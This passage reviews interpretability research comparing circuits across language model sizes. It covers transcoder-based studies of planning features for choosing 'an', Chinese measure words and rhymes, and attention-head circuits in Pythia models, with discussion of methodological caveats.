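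Hanna and Ameisen then tested the planning features by changing their activations. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in examples that a model had answered correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in examples that the model had got wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen active features did not help. The effects were much weaker when they held the model's other features at their original values, so the planning features must affect "an" largely through later features.

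These interventions depend less on which features a transcoder learns than a comparison of individual nodes would. A transcoder trained with another seed might split the idea of accounting among different features, but if the model uses that idea to choose the article, removing the new features should also make "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen did not repeat the experiment with a second set of transcoders, so this remains a prediction.

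Differences between the transcoders are more likely to distort comparisons of how many planning features each model has. The 0.6B and 1.7B models had very few on prompts that require "an", while the 14B model had many. The rise in L0 could produce part of that trend. The fixed width has the opposite effect, since the 14B model has fewer features per neuron and might be expected to have fewer specific ones. Comparisons of the size of an intervention's effect have a similar problem, because multiplying ten features by five changes a model more than multiplying two features by five.

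Comparisons within one model avoid both problems because the transcoders stay the same. The 4B and 8B models each had many more planning features active when they chose "an" correctly than when they did not. This is better evidence that these models sometimes fail because they do not activate their planning features enough, although the examples they got right may involve words that the transcoders happen to represent well.

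Missing features are harder to interpret than the effects of interventions. In the task with "is" and "are", the models' circuits had features for 1, less often for 2 and 3, and seldom for higher numbers. Hanna and Ameisen are unsure whether the models lack such representations or the transcoders missed them. Either possibility could also explain the result in a Spanish version of the article task, where interventions had little effect because the circuits contained few planning features.

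Interventions can sometimes detect a step for which the transcoders have no feature. Hanna and Ameisen also studied ten Chinese sentences that require a measure word, a word like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They swapped the planning features of one sentence for those of another. This changed the measure word as intended in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Holding the later features fixed cut the effect roughly in half, so later MLPs must help choose the measure word, even though many circuits had no feature for the particular word.

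The planning that emerged was mostly short-range. In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 14B model switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of preparation for the rhyme.

### Circuits made of attention heads

Before transcoder circuits became common, researchers usually built circuits from a model's own attention heads and MLPs. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced such circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task, they ranked the connections between components by importance and looked for the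 smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

They found that models of different sizes tended to use similar algorithms and types of heads. For example, heads that copy the correct name appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size they examined. Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models contained more components.

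This method needs no trained dictionary, so a new seed or width cannot change the list of possible nodes. The heads of two models still have no natural one-to-one correspondence, so Tigges and colleagues matched them by function, using scores for behaviours such as copying a name or continuing a repeated sequence. Two heads with the same score could still behave differently on other text. The growth in circuit size has a problem similar to the one with transcoder width, because a larger model can divide the same work among more heads.

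*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) later tested consistency across model seeds instead of model sizes. It examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia-14M, an even smaller model. These heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every training run. This suggests that the timing was not specific to a single run, but the test covers only one simple behaviour in one very small model.

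Circuits made of heads also reveal little about the computation that transcoders are meant to explain, because each MLP is a single node. Some of the tasks Tigges and colleagues studied depend mainly on MLPs and involve few attention heads. For those tasks, two models could have circuits with MLPs at the same relative depths, even if those MLPs compute quite different things. Tigges and colleagues hoped others would check their conclusions on circuits made of SAE features, but that check would be subject to the effects of seed, width and L0 that their own method avoids.
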